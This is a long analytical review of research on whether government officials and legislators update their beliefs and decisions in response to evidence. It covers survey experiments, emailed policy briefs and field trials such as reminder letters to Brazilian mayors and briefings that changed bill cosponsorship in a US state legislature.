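With two equal groups and no other complications, the standard errors would be about 0.18 for the Jamaican trial and 0.05 for the Colombian one. A ratio of 1.8 is then correct if $t$ is about 0.18, and the ratio of 5.4 for the two American trials is correct if $t$ is about 0.08. Neither value of $t$ is unreasonably large, given that officials' own guesses varied by 0.22. Officials who seem to neglect sample size could therefore be sensibly cautious about whether a result would hold elsewhere.

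This is only a possible defence, and one finding doesn't fit it well. If officials worried about whether results would transfer, we might expect them to trust trials from Colombia and Jamaica more than American ones, but on average they didn't. In the follow-up survey, however, some officials said they preferred the American studies because the United States has a higher standard of living. Hjort and colleagues suggest that some officials saw their municipalities as more like rich countries and others saw theirs as more like poor ones.

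Vivalt and Coville's participants were judging replications, so they had less reason to ignore precision. Some saw results with narrow confidence intervals (the range of effects compatible with the data), some saw wide ones and some saw no intervals. Vivalt and Coville conclude that participants paid too little attention to the width, which they call variance neglect, but their evidence for it is mixed. They ran the main test on three sets of answers. One gave a significant result, another pointed the same way but wasn't significant, and the third pointed slightly the other way. Their estimate of the typical bias is clearly different from zero, though it depends more on their model than the main test does.

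The participants noticed the intervals and disliked imprecise evidence, even if they may have believed it too readily. In another part of the survey, they divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choices would be carried out. Seeing wide intervals for cash transfers lowered the share they gave to that programme by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for research by 5.7 points.

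A follow-up experiment suggests that confidence intervals are a poor way to convey precision. Vivalt and Coville asked 877 online workers how many tokens they would pay for study results of varying quality. An ideal reader with the same priors would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. The workers offered 22 and 17 when they saw 95% confidence intervals. They did slightly better when they saw the equivalent sample sizes, offering 26 and 15. They also offered more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that carried the same information. These workers were members of the public, and officials might respond differently.

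Officials do respond to the quality of evidence when the difference is large. In *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* (Good Authority), Daniel Bergan and colleagues describe an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. They chose two policies that conservatives tend to favour (a policing strategy called focused deterrence, and stand-your-ground laws on self-defence) and two that liberals tend to favour (cash assistance and rent control). Each official read strong or weak evidence on two of the four. The strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and the weak evidence came from one small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

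The updating benchmark can't determine whether one point is right, because support for a policy depends on values as well as expected effects. It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from quality, because the messages differ in content as well as strength. The strong message on cash assistance drew on reviews which found that such assistance isn't associated with people working less, while the weak one cited a news story about a programme in Birmingham, Alabama. *What policymakers want* (2026) avoids this problem by varying each feature separately, including sample size, type of study and cost. It asks policymakers which programmes they would recommend for testing or implementation.

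### Good news and bad news

Officials might also give evidence more weight when it suggests a programme works better than they had thought. If so, an equal mix of encouraging and discouraging studies would leave them more optimistic than before, and more research wouldn't necessarily correct the error.

Vivalt and Coville tested whether people give good news more weight than bad by randomly showing them a result two percentage points above or below their own estimate. In one version of the analysis, participants gave the good news 0.17 more weight, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the result and 1 means adopting it. The difference shrinks to 0.08 and is no longer significant when the analysis excludes people whose weights fell outside that scale. Policymakers were not significantly more or less prone to the bias than the other groups, but with only about 80 of them, the study could have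 missed a moderate difference.

Hjort and colleagues found no such asymmetry in Brazil, where the overall difference was 0.02. But bad news there usually came from the larger trials, which officials trusted more, and that could have hidden a preference for good news. When the team analysed large and small trials separately, the differences were 0.12 and 0.10, with standard errors of 0.21 and 0.11. Those estimates are compatible both with no bias and with one as large as Vivalt and Coville found. The evidence that officials favour good news is suggestive at best, and it's weaker for elected politicians than for people who attend workshops on evaluation.

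### Whether bigger effects count for more

An official can believe exactly what a study reports and still ignore the size of the effect when making a decision. Toma and Bell studied this in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2022), with 191 employees of 22 American federal agencies, most of them quite senior. Each employee read about six hypothetical programmes, usually close to their own work, and chose the highest cost at which they would support funding each one, from under $1,000 to $1 billion. Toma and Bell did not measure beliefs before and after.

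Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed an outcome that matters in itself, such as health, or only a step towards one, such as clicks on an advertisement. They multiplied these features into a single measure of impact and estimated an elasticity, the percentage change in what officials would pay for a programme when its impact rises by 1%. The elasticity was 0.33, so officials valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much, and one with a thousand times the impact about ten times as much. Officials responded most to how long the effects lasted, with an elasticity of 0.58, compared with 0.24 for the number of people reached.

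An elasticity of 1 is a convenient benchmark, but a lower elasticity isn't always a mistake. Budgets are limited, and an official may see some value in launching a programme whatever its size. An official may also doubt a very large claimed effect and adjust it towards what such programmes usually achieve. Under the updating rule, officials should make this adjustment, which would produce an elasticity below 1.

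Toma and Bell tested two decision aids to find out whether officials were also struggling with the arithmetic. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side, with different impacts, and raised the elasticity by 0.26, to about 0.59. The other, a calculator that displayed the annual cost per person helped next to each possible price, raised it by 0.20, to about 0.53. Officials could have worked out the calculator's figures from the description they already had, so their original answers can't have reflected only their preferences.

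The aids may also have steered people. A side-by-side display draws attention to the one number that differs and makes the purpose of the exercise easy to guess. With the calculator, an official could settle on an acceptable cost per person and stick to it, which would automatically push the elasticity towards 1. The safer conclusion is that officials underreact to scale when they have to do the sums themselves, and that a cost per person or a direct comparison reduces this. Without the aids, other officials may well underreact more than the participants did, because the participants were probably more comfortable with such figures than their colleagues. Most invitations came through agencies' evidence leads and a programme of evaluation workshops, and only 13% of those invited completed the survey. In a parallel experiment, 500 members of the American public underreacted more than the officials,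 with an elasticity of 0.21.

### Party and ideology

Politicians don't usually split by party over preschool programmes and school meals. On subjects where they do, they may engage in motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence so as to reach the conclusion they prefer, for instance by looking for flaws only in unwelcome studies.

Hjort and colleagues tested whether officials in Brazil gave extra weight to results that confirmed their leanings, meaning results even higher than a high expectation or even lower than a low one. If anything, officials did the opposite, giving these results 0.12 less weight than others. But few of these officials had much to lose politically by changing their estimate of a preschool programme.

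Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, chose more divisive subjects. Lee invited a random sample from a contact list of elected and appointed officials in nearly all American townships, municipalities, counties and state legislative districts with at least 1,000 people. The survey presented established expert findings on three state and local policy debates. Some findings were more likely to suit Republicans and others Democrats. Lee compared answers between officials and also between different points for the same officials. Both their beliefs and their policy preferences moved towards the evidence, whether or not it was welcome. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, call the published study "nearly perfectly replicable". This supports the analysis, but it doesn't show that a new sample of officials would respond the same way.

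The benchmark helps interpret a pattern that is easy to misread in such surveys, in which the officials who disagree most with a finding move furthest towards it. Suppose two officials both give a finding a weight of one-third. One starts 3 points away from it and moves by 1 point, while the other starts 9 points away and moves by 3. The second official moves further, but both are equally open to the evidence. So when opponents of a finding move further than its supporters, that alone doesn't show that they are more open-minded.

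*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) found that the Danish politicians in its experiments tended to misread evidence that went against their attitudes.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Lee's result, because the two studies set different tasks. The American officials learned what experts had concluded, while the Danish politicians had to interpret the evidence themselves, which gave their attitudes more room to bias their judgment. Officials can also accept a conclusion on the experts' authority, without examining the underlying figures.

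The measures also differ. Lee recorded how far beliefs and preferences moved, while misreading concerns whether people interpret the evidence correctly. A group can move towards the evidence on average even if many of its members misread it. Suppose 100 politicians see evidence against their view. If 60 read it correctly and move 1 point towards it, and 40 misread it and move half a point away, the average still moves 0.4 points towards the evidence. Someone who saw only that average would conclude that politicians listen to evidence, even though 40 of the 100 misread it.

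The experiment by Bergan and colleagues used both kinds of measure, and its results offer some support for this explanation. Ideology affected how officials judged the evidence on two of the four policies. Conservatives were more likely than others to find weak evidence on rent control convincing, but this difference disappeared when the evidence was strong. On cash assistance, they found even strong evidence less convincing than others did. Yet strong evidence raised support for all four policies. Lee's findings could also look more hopeful than the Danish ones because the studies differed in country and subject. A direct test would give the same officials raw figures on one divisive issue and an expert's summary on another.

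Even officials who update sensibly can remain far apart. If one party's officials expect a gain of 10 from a policy and the other's expect 2, and all of them give the same study a weight of one-third, the gap shrinks from 8 to about 5.3. This fits with the results of Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021). *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* found that American officials had more accurate factual beliefs than the public but were just as divided by party. Enough shared evidence should eventually bring the two sides together, so the lasting division suggests that officials see different evidence in ordinary life, or that they treat it less fairly than they do in a survey.

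### Disappointing results

In a study published in 2024, Guglielmo Briscese and John List showed policymakers the results of a large field experiment, which found that a widely used incentive to open college savings accounts had no effect. The policymakers had been too optimistic about the incentive and adjusted their views, but they then showed less demand for further experiments. This is surprising, since learning that one incentive fails is normally a reason to test others. A brief can evidently correct a belief while making its reader less willing to seek more evidence.

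In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (2026), Briscese and List describe a second survey to find out why. They planned to recruit 100 to 300 people who run savings programmes for American states, partly through a conference in June 2026. The document is a pre-analysis plan, which commits researchers to their methods in advance. It dates from May 2026 and contains no results.

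The new survey asks participants about a trial in which letters told employees how much their co-workers were saving for retirement. The letters had no significant effect. Participants first predict the trial's results and can win a $50 voucher for a good forecast. One group then sees no results, another sees the results, and a third sees the results along with reasons to trust them, such as the trial's size and its publication in a leading journal. Everyone divides a hypothetical $100,000 between new trials, wider use of the letters, a modified repeat of the trial and existing programmes. They also divide 100 lottery tickets between two real prizes, a free evaluation by University of Chicago researchers and a $1,000 donation to charity.

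If officials lose interest in experiments because they distrust a disappointing study, the reasons to trust it should make them lose less interest. If interest falls just as much in both groups that saw the results, Briscese and List will take this as a sign of real aversion to experiments with unwelcome findings. They also ask about fear of bad publicity and budget cuts.

Even with 300 participants, or about 100 in each group, the planned sample is too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations between the two groups that see results, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that trust doesn't matter. Officials also give only one estimate of how well such letters work, so the survey can measure what they want to do after bad news but not how much their beliefs changed.

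### What an answer given minutes later leaves open

In the Brazilian experiment, officials gave their second estimate minutes after seeing the result, when the figure was fresh in their minds and they had met no one who disputed it. The change in their estimates may have partly faded within a week, or grown as they talked to colleagues. Their immediate answers can't show whether either happened.

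The estimates also apply only to evidence that someone has taken in. Hjort and colleagues checked that officials had at least registered the result, and Vivalt and Coville had interviewers sit with participants, who typically spent about half an hour on the survey.

People may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. This is less of a worry in the Brazilian experiment, because the officials worked privately and mostly didn't just repeat the study's figure. It is more of a worry when an interviewer is present, or when a survey presents evidence for a policy and then immediately asks officials whether they support it.

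Participants also didn't have to defend their new estimates. Lowering an estimate on a tablet does a mayor no harm, but admitting in public that a favoured programme works less well than promised may hurt the mayor politically.

Hjort and colleagues did measure something closer to behaviour than beliefs. At the end of the experiment, officials could bid lottery tickets for practical advice on running an early childhood programme. Officials randomly shown more favourable evidence came to expect more from the programme and bid more for the advice. The team concludes that the change in belief caused the higher bids. This assumes that the trials affected bids only through beliefs about the programme's effect, but a trial's size or location might also have made the programme look easier to run. Even if the team is right, a bid for advice shows only interest in a policy, not adoption, so the team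 ran a second experiment on reminder letters to taxpayers and checked 15 to 24 months later what municipalities had done.

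## Trials of evidence summaries sent to legislators and health officials

Outside survey experiments, researchers have sent summaries to working officials and recorded whether they opened them, clicked on a link, rated them as useful or later used the language of research in public. Most of these trials compared one version of a summary with another, without a control group that received no summary.

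### Stories and data in health briefs

Brownson and colleagues (2011) tested four briefs on mammography with American state legislators, legislative staff and senior administrators. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016) describe the trial in *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*. Each participant received one brief, which used either statistics or two personal stories, and either state or local figures. Only 291 of the roughly 830 people Brownson's team approached took part.

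Participants rated every version as easy to understand and credible, with averages between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5. They were less sure that they would use it. On that question, the data and story versions averaged 3.3 to 3.4, but the overall averages hid opposite reactions:

| Likelihood of using the brief (1 to 5) | Data with state figures | Story with state figures |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 4.1 | 3.1 |
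| Legislative staff | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The trial is weak evidence that briefs for legislators should have numbers and briefs for their staff should have stories. Its 291 participants were spread over three professions and four briefs, which leaves about 24 people in each combination. The differences between versions have p-values of 0.018 for legislators and 0.041 for staff, which is not strong support when a team compares several ratings in three professions. The briefs also shared half their pages, including figures on breast cancer deaths and uninsured women, so people who received a story saw plenty of data too.

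In a later trial, *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, 331 local policymakers each read one of four briefs on obesity: a standard one, one with a story, one that framed the problem in terms of risk, and one with both. Again, no version scored significantly higher than the others. Across all four, 87% of readers found the brief understandable and 77% found it believable, but only 42% said they were likely to use it, so clear writing evidently isn't enough by itself to get a brief used.

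In the same survey, 92% of policymakers said local data were important in deciding what to work on, and 89% said the same of cost-effectiveness data. A much larger trial tested whether such information would make legislators open an email.

### One-page briefs for state legislators

*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which researchers sent two emails to American state legislators in March and April 2021. The first reached 6,509 legislators and the second 6,153. The emails were about adverse childhood experiences, such as abuse and neglect, which raise the risk of mental illness and drug problems later in life. Each one summarized some evidence, linked to a one-page brief and offered a consultation with a researcher.

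Legislators in some states received national figures on these experiences. Others received figures for their own state, and a third group received state figures and estimates of what child maltreatment cost the state's public services. The subject lines differed in the same way. An invisible image in each email recorded whether anyone opened it, and links unique to each recipient recorded clicks.

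| | National data | State data | State data and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened first email | 18.5% | 14.9% | 22.8% |
| Opened second email | 15.2% | 16.1% | 20.9% |
| Clicked in first email | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Clicked in second email | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.1% |

Adding costs to state data raised the first email's opening rate by 7.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 53%. The resulting rate was 4.3 points, or 23%, higher than the rate for national data. Purtle and colleagues report smaller relative increases (42.6% and 20.8%) because they divide each difference by the average of the two rates rather than the lower one. State data without costs had no consistent advantage over national data, although policymakers say they want local figures.

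Purtle and colleagues attribute the extra opens to the subject line's mention of economic impact. The cost estimates in the brief can't have caused them, because people see the subject line first. The extra opens didn't lead to a detectable increase in clicks or consultation requests. There were only 16 requests after the first email and 22 after the second.

The extra readers may still have been interested. Legislators who received national data clicked roughly once for every six opens. If the additional 4.3% who opened the email about costs had clicked at that rate, clicks would have risen by about 0.7 points. The trial could not reliably have detected a rise of less than about 1.5 points, even if every legislator had responded independently.

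The effect on opening came entirely from Democrats. In the first email, 28.4% of Democrats opened the version with costs and 19.3% opened the version with national data. Among Republicans, 17.4% opened the version with costs and 17.8% opened the version with national data. This surprised the team, because Republican legislators had placed more value on economic evidence than Democrats in earlier surveys. Republicans were also less likely to open the version with state data, which 11.3% opened, than the one with national data. Purtle and colleagues point to another experiment with an unexpected partisan split, in which fictional stories about affected people raised Democratic legislators' support for evidence-based childcare policies and lowered Republicans' support.

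The results on opening have a more basic problem. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each group so that legislators wouldn't share different versions with each other, and legislators in the same state tended to respond alike. The trial is therefore closer to a comparison of 50 states than of 6,509 independent people. When the team took this into account, its best estimates hardly changed, but none of the effects on opening was statistically significant. For the first email, the odds ratio for opening the version that mentioned costs, compared with the version that used national data, was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 2.66), so mentioning costs could have nearly halved the odds of opening or more than doubled them.

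Purtle and colleagues treat the analysis that ignores similarity between legislators in the same state as their main one, because the trial was too small for the version that accounts for it. But low statistical power is a reason to be less certain, and ignoring that similarity doesn't remove the uncertainty. They calculated that the smallest odds ratio they could reliably detect was 6.42, equivalent to raising the opening rate from 18.5% to about 59%. The width of their confidence interval suggests a threshold nearer 3, or an opening rate of about 41%. Either increase is far larger than a subject line is likely to produce.

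Email systems could also have produced some of the differences. Purtle and colleagues note that some mail servers block tracking images, and argue that random assignment should spread this error evenly. It would if thousands of legislators had been assigned individually, but the trial assigned whole states, about 17 to each group, so a few legislatures whose servers block images could make a whole group look less interested. The difference between the parties is less vulnerable to this error, since Democrats and Republicans in a statehouse probably use the same server, but the team's test of that difference also treated legislators as independent.

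The evidence for an overall gap between the parties is stronger. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to open the first email (22.7% against 15.3%) and to click on its link (4.5% against 2.1%), whichever version they received. These differences remained after the team accounted for states. They may reflect reactions to the subject or the university sender as much as any general attitude to research.

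### Which information politicians choose to see

A field experiment in Denmark assigned politicians individually and so avoided the problem of clustering. About a month before the local elections of November 2021, political scientists emailed 6,281 candidates and offered each a short report on public schools or climate change in their region. The email described the report as covering one of four things, chosen at random: statistics, public opinion, party positions, or media coverage. The analysis included 6,035 candidates, after exclusions for failed emails and other reasons.

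Overall, 25.3% of them clicked on the link. The rate was 26.9% for statistics, 26.5% for public opinion, 24.4% for parties and 23.2% for the media. Only the gap between statistics and the media, 3.7 points or 14%, was clearly larger than chance would produce. Among sitting councillors, 28.9% clicked for statistics and 18.9% for the media, a gap of 10 points.

The researchers had expected the opposite order, with candidates most interested in what their rivals were saying and least interested in raw statistics. The candidates may already have known their rivals' positions, or assumed that a university would be better at statistics than at political gossip. In interviews with 18 candidates, most said they valued statistics for working out whether a citizen's complaint reflected a real problem. One also admitted to using figures strategically to support a position already taken.

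The Danish click rate was about eight times the rate for the first American email, but the gap is a poor measure of how much more interested Danish politicians were in evidence, because a click rate also depends on how much the email leaves out. The Danish email revealed nothing about the findings, so curious readers had to click. The American email summarized the evidence, so a busy reader could learn the main point without opening the brief. The Danish candidates also had no staff to handle their email, and many had never held office.

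Each of these candidates saw only one offer, and a direct choice would show more about preferences. In *Filtering Facts*, Senninger and Hansen study this question by presenting 1,882 Austrian candidates from 2024 with two types of high-quality evidence on a Danish welfare reform.

### Fact sheets and what legislators said in public

Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, went beyond email activity to study what legislators wrote on social media. Their programme, SCOPE, built on the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which matches researchers with legislative staff and which a separate trial tested in Congress. Researchers wrote one- or two-page fact sheets on subjects that legislative staff had been asking about. The team then emailed the fact sheets under the researchers' names, with an offer to answer questions.

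The trial covered state and territorial legislators on health committees during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. A computer assigned 3,034 offices to the programme and 1,016 to a control group that received nothing. The programme sent its offices up to 75 emails each over about a year. Each mailing led to an average of two meaningful interactions, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. If most of the 3,034 offices received each mailing, fewer than one in a thousand responded in this way.

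Scott and colleagues searched legislators' original posts about COVID-19 for around 200 phrases associated with research. They report that legislators in the programme produced 24% more posts containing such phrases, with a confidence interval from 4% to 48%. This is one of the few signs from trials that emailed summaries affect anything officials do in public.

The effect was small in absolute terms. Over 16 months, legislators in the programme averaged 1.59 of these posts and those in the control group averaged 1.36, a difference of about one post for every four legislators. About 70% of all legislators wrote none. The averages differ by 17% rather than the reported 24% because the 24% comes from a statistical model that separates legislators who would never write such a post from those who might, and it applies only to those who might. The model is reasonable for data with so many zeros,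 but the result depends on it. A rough test of the plain averages gives a p-value of about 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

It's also unclear how much the posts had to do with evidence. Most of the increase was in what the team calls conceptual use, which covers terms such as "risk factors", "disparities" and "social determinants". A legislator can pick up these terms without learning or citing a finding. Posts with technical language about data and analysis rose by 67% in the model, from only 0.10 per legislator to 0.17. Scott and colleagues did not check whether any of the posts were accurate.

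Posts about creating or sharing new knowledge became less common. The abstract reports a 31% fall, but the ratio in the results is 0.31, which means a fall of 69%. The raw averages were 0.05 and 0.08 posts. Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who received regular research may have felt less need to call for more of it. With so few posts, though, the fall could easily be due to chance.

Some features of the trial would make it understate the programme's effect. Legislators in the two groups shared buildings and sometimes staff, so fact sheets could have reached the control group. The team also counted only posts about COVID-19, though the fact sheets covered other subjects too, such as violence and substance use. However, the programme included dozens of emails, a named researcher, an invitation to reply and help with meetings. The trial can't separate the effect of the fact sheets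 from the rest, so someone who sends a single unsolicited brief shouldn't expect the same result.

### What systematic reviews can and cannot conclude

Petkovic and colleagues searched for trials that tested summaries of systematic reviews on health policymakers and managers, and found six. The same team published a second version in 2018, but both versions use searches from 2016 and the same six trials, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither includes the emails to state legislators or SCOPE, which came later.

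Several of the conclusions rest on very few trials:

| What the trials measured | Trials | People | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in decisions | 2 | 399 | Little or no difference |
| Knowledge, understanding or beliefs | 4 | 676 | Mostly little or no difference, though one redesigned table helped |
| Perceived ease of understanding | 2 | 356 | All versions of one brief were easy; a layered summary was easier than a full review |
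| Perceived usefulness | 3 | 443 | Mixed |
| Perceived credibility | 1 | 291 | Little or no difference between versions |

The best-known conclusion from the six trials is that summaries are probably easier to understand than complete systematic reviews, but only one trial compared the two directly. Opiyo and colleagues (2013) studied 77 health professionals in Kenya with roles in policy and care for newborns and children. They received either full reviews, reviews with a table of the main findings, or a layered summary with a short overview followed by a narrative report and the full review. About 60% found the full reviews harder to read than the narrative reports. But 51% found the full reviews easier to read than the tables, and 26% found the tables easier. Shortening a document doesn't necessarily make it clearer, particularly if it is reduced to a table of numbers.

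People also didn't show better understanding of the summaries they found easier to read. Opiyo and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how many clinical questions they answered correctly. Petkovic and colleagues describe the results as leaning in favour of the summaries, but the odds ratios they report, 0.59 and 0.66, would normally mean that people given the summaries did slightly worse. Both confidence intervals include no difference.

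Better design can improve understanding. In a trial of 290 health professionals, guideline developers and researchers, a redesigned table of findings raised the share who could determine the difference in risk between two treatments by 63 percentage points. The table presented baseline risks as percentages and showed the difference directly, so readers didn't have to calculate it. The federal employees in Toma and Bell's study likewise responded more to a programme's impact when they had a calculator to do the sums.

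There is even less evidence on whether officials use the summaries in decisions. In one of the two trials, Brownson and colleagues asked only how likely people were to use the brief. In the other, the Canadian trial by Dobbins and colleagues (2009), tailored messages had no significant effect on reported use of research. That trial followed 108 public health departments. One group had access to an online library of research, another also received seven emails about relevant reviews, and a third received the emails and had a knowledge broker, a specialist whose job was to help staff find and apply research.

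Petkovic and colleagues report that departments in the email group gained an average of 1.67 programmes to promote healthy body weight in children (confidence interval 0.37 to 2.97). Those with only the library lost an average of 0.28, and those with both the emails and the broker lost 0.19. If the emails caused the gain, it's hard to see why adding a broker would cancel it. Perhaps the broker distracted staff from the emails, but this pattern also makes it more likely that the gain was partly luck. The emails seemed to work best in departments that already valued research highly.

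Neither trial had a group that received no help with finding research, so "little or no difference" doesn't mean summaries are useless. The UK's Food Standards Agency labels briefs "non-effective" in a table based on the available literature, but these trials can't support so strong a conclusion. Arnautu and Dagenais's finding is more favourable, but it concerns perceived usefulness rather than decisions.

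### What a click can and cannot show

Email tracking can miss real opens and record false ones. If a server blocks tracking images, a legislator can read an email carefully and still be counted as having ignored it. Some security software loads images and tests links before anyone has seen the message. The two errors distort results differently. Suppose that 10% of officials really open one version of an email and 15% open another, a relative difference of 50%. If servers block tracking for 40% of them at random, the recorded rates fall to 6% and 9%, but the relative difference is still 50%. If software instead opens 20% of the emails automatically, the recorded rates rise to 28% and 32%, and the relative difference shrinks to 14%.

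Even an accurate record doesn't show who opened the email. Purtle and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the responses of offices, because they couldn't tell legislators from staff. This matters if legislators and staff want different things, as results from the screening briefs suggest they may. A subject line that appeals to an assistant may get many opens without interesting the legislator.

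Opening a document does not imply agreement with it. The Danish researchers expected candidates to click on reports about rival parties because candidates would want to prepare for attacks. An official might open a brief on a proposed regulation for the same reason, or because a constituent has just asked about it. The same caution applies to an experiment that emailed state legislators about AI policy and tracked their clicks.

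Clicks are still worth measuring because they don't depend on officials volunteering for a study or describing their own behaviour honestly. This allowed Purtle and colleagues to include 94% of American state legislators.

Clicks also roughly limit how many people a linked brief can influence. The first American email produced 208 clicks. If each click led somebody to read the brief, and the brief gave an opinion to 27% of those readers, the largest gain in the 2012 trial, about 56 offices would have formed a view. That is less than 1% of the offices that received the email, and the figure would still be under 2% if tracking had missed half of the clicks. Improving the brief could not raise it much, because most recipients never opened the brief. The email's own text reaches more people, which is why Purtle and colleagues advise putting the most important findings there.

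## Field experiments that track what officials did

A few researchers have recorded decisions that, unlike opening an email, commit an official to something, such as cosponsoring a bill or changing how a town collects its taxes. Three field experiments report that officials acted on what researchers told them, but in all three the officials received more than a document.

### Reminder letters in Brazil

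The second experiment by Hjort and colleagues took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors in late 2016. It covered 1,818 mayors of municipalities with between 5,000 and 100,000 residents. The team randomly chose 881 and invited them by email and text message to a session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 received no invitation but could attend the convention's regular sessions.

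A local instructor spent half an hour explaining to mayors what an impact evaluation is, showing them a template for a tax reminder letter, and reporting how well such letters had worked. In one of the trials the session drew on, conducted in Peru, a simple reminder increased tax compliance by 10%, and one adding that most people pay on time increased it by 20%. The mayors then had 15 minutes for questions and left with a printed policy brief containing the same information.

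Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. When surveyed 15 to 24 months later, 31.7% of respondents in the control group said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third.

This is the effect of attending, not of being invited. Mayors with a college education were 15 points more likely to attend, so instead of comparing those who came with those who stayed away, the team used the random invitation:

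$$\text{effect of attending} = \frac{\text{adoption if invited} - \text{adoption if not invited}}{\text{attendance if invited} - \text{attendance if not invited}}$$

The invitation raised attendance by about 37 percentage points, so an effect of 10.3 points for attending implies an effect of about 4 points for being invited, or roughly one extra municipality adopting the policy for every 26 invited.

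The calculation assumes that the invitation worked only by bringing mayors to the session. This isn't quite true, because the team later emailed a link to the brief to invited mayors who had not come. Few of them clicked on it, so the error is probably small.

A bigger worry is that the result could be due to chance. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, and the result just misses the usual threshold for significance. An experiment this precise has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if attending raises adoption by at least about 15 points. The true effect could easily be half the reported one.

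Nine callers spent ten months telephoning municipalities to find out which had adopted the policy. They didn't know the hypothesis or which mayors the team had invited. They reached the chief tax official in 75% of municipalities, the mayor in 51%, and at least one of the two in 81%. A municipality therefore counts as having adopted the policy if one of these two officials said it sent reminders.

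Hjort and colleagues checked in several ways whether officials were exaggerating. Tax officials had less reason than mayors to flatter the researchers, but their answers showed almost the same effect (10.3 points, against 11.3 for mayors). The callers also asked whether the reminders told taxpayers that Brazil had reformed its constitution in 1988. Excluding the people who said yes, who were presumably not listening, lowered the estimate only to 9.3 points. Invited municipalities also didn't report more use of electronic procurement, which the session hadn't covered. Systematic exaggeration therefore seems unlikely, but the measure is broad, since reminders could include text messages and flyers as well as letters.

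The session also changed beliefs. The instructor had given 12% as the main estimate of the effect of reminder letters. More than a year later, guesses in the control group missed that figure by an average of 7 percentage points, and attending the session reduced the error by 1.4 points. Tax officials' guesses improved about as much as mayors' did, although only the mayors had been invited. Some mayors must have passed the information on, and Hjort and colleagues suggest that the printed brief made this easier.

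None of this proves that the evidence persuaded the mayors. They may have just learned that reminder letters exist, though a third of the control group already used them. The session may have made tax collection seem more urgent, though invited municipalities were no more likely to offer financial incentives for paying on time, another common policy. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

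They also chose a policy that mayors could easily adopt. Mayors wanted more revenue and controlled local tax enforcement, and the letters were cheap, simple and uncontroversial. The team's other experiment concerned preschool programmes, which cost far more, so a mayor whose opinion of them improves may still be unable to afford one.

### Briefings in a state legislature

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) studied a smaller decision. In 2015 Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for a Southern US state legislature's veterans caucus, an informal group of legislators from both parties who share an interest in veterans' affairs. He met 76 legislators and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from the 16 pending on the subject.

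Zelizer gave legislators a one-page report on each bill, which named its sponsors and set out the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. One bill concerned a public scholarship that ended after a set number of courses. Students training to be military officers take extra courses, so they could lose up to two semesters of support. The bill would have exempted those courses from the limit, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss the views of other politicians or interest groups.

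Every legislator Zelizer approached agreed to a meeting. He briefed 74 in person and one by phone. The last missed the appointment, so Zelizer briefed the legislator's assistant.

The main outcome was whether a legislator cosponsored a bill, which means publicly signing on as a supporter. Zelizer compared how often each legislator cosponsored the four bills on which they received a briefing with how often they cosponsored the other 12. Legislators differ greatly in how often they cosponsor bills, so if he had briefed only half of them and compared the two halves, a few frequent cosponsors in one group could have distorted the result. In his design, a legislator's habits affect both rates equally. If briefings had no effect, a legislator who usually cosponsors half of all veterans bills should sign about two of the four briefed bills and six of the other 12. Each legislator was briefed on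 a different random selection of bills, so popular bills should be about as common among the briefed bills as among the rest.

The design also provided 1,216 combinations of legislator and bill from only 76 legislators. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they received a briefing and 8.1% of the others. This gap of 5.4 points is clearly significant, and adjusting for differences between legislators and between bills reduces it to 5.0 points. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer described this as one extra cosponsorship for every 20 legislators. That figure is for a single bill, and each meeting covered four bills, so there was one extra cosponsorship for about every five meetings.

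Comparing legislators with themselves can overstate the total gain from briefings. If legislators are willing to sign only a few bills, a briefing may lead them to sign one bill instead of another. Zelizer found little evidence that briefings on some bills affected support for others. The comparison could also understate the effect, because legislators may have passed information to colleagues who shared their offices.

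One bill had a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings were critical of it. Among legislators he had not briefed on this bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Both rates were about 16 points lower among those he had briefed. This is evidence that the meetings did more than remind legislators that a bill existed, since a reminder should have raised support. But the difference in votes rests on few legislators. Only five of the 21 he briefed did not vote for the bill, compared with four of the other 55. Zelizer also singled out the bill after seeing what had happened to it, which he acknowledges weakens the result.

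The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote and was asking for cosponsors during the floor debate. Some briefed legislators may therefore have held back because the briefing left them with outdated information.

The flawed bill also affects the study's overall result, an increase of about 60% in cosponsorship, because it attracted 56 of the 115 cosponsorships. On the other 15 bills, legislators cosponsored about 9.9% of those Zelizer had briefed them on and 3.6% of the rest. Favourable briefings therefore nearly tripled a very low rate, while the 60% figure averages their effect with that of a critical briefing.

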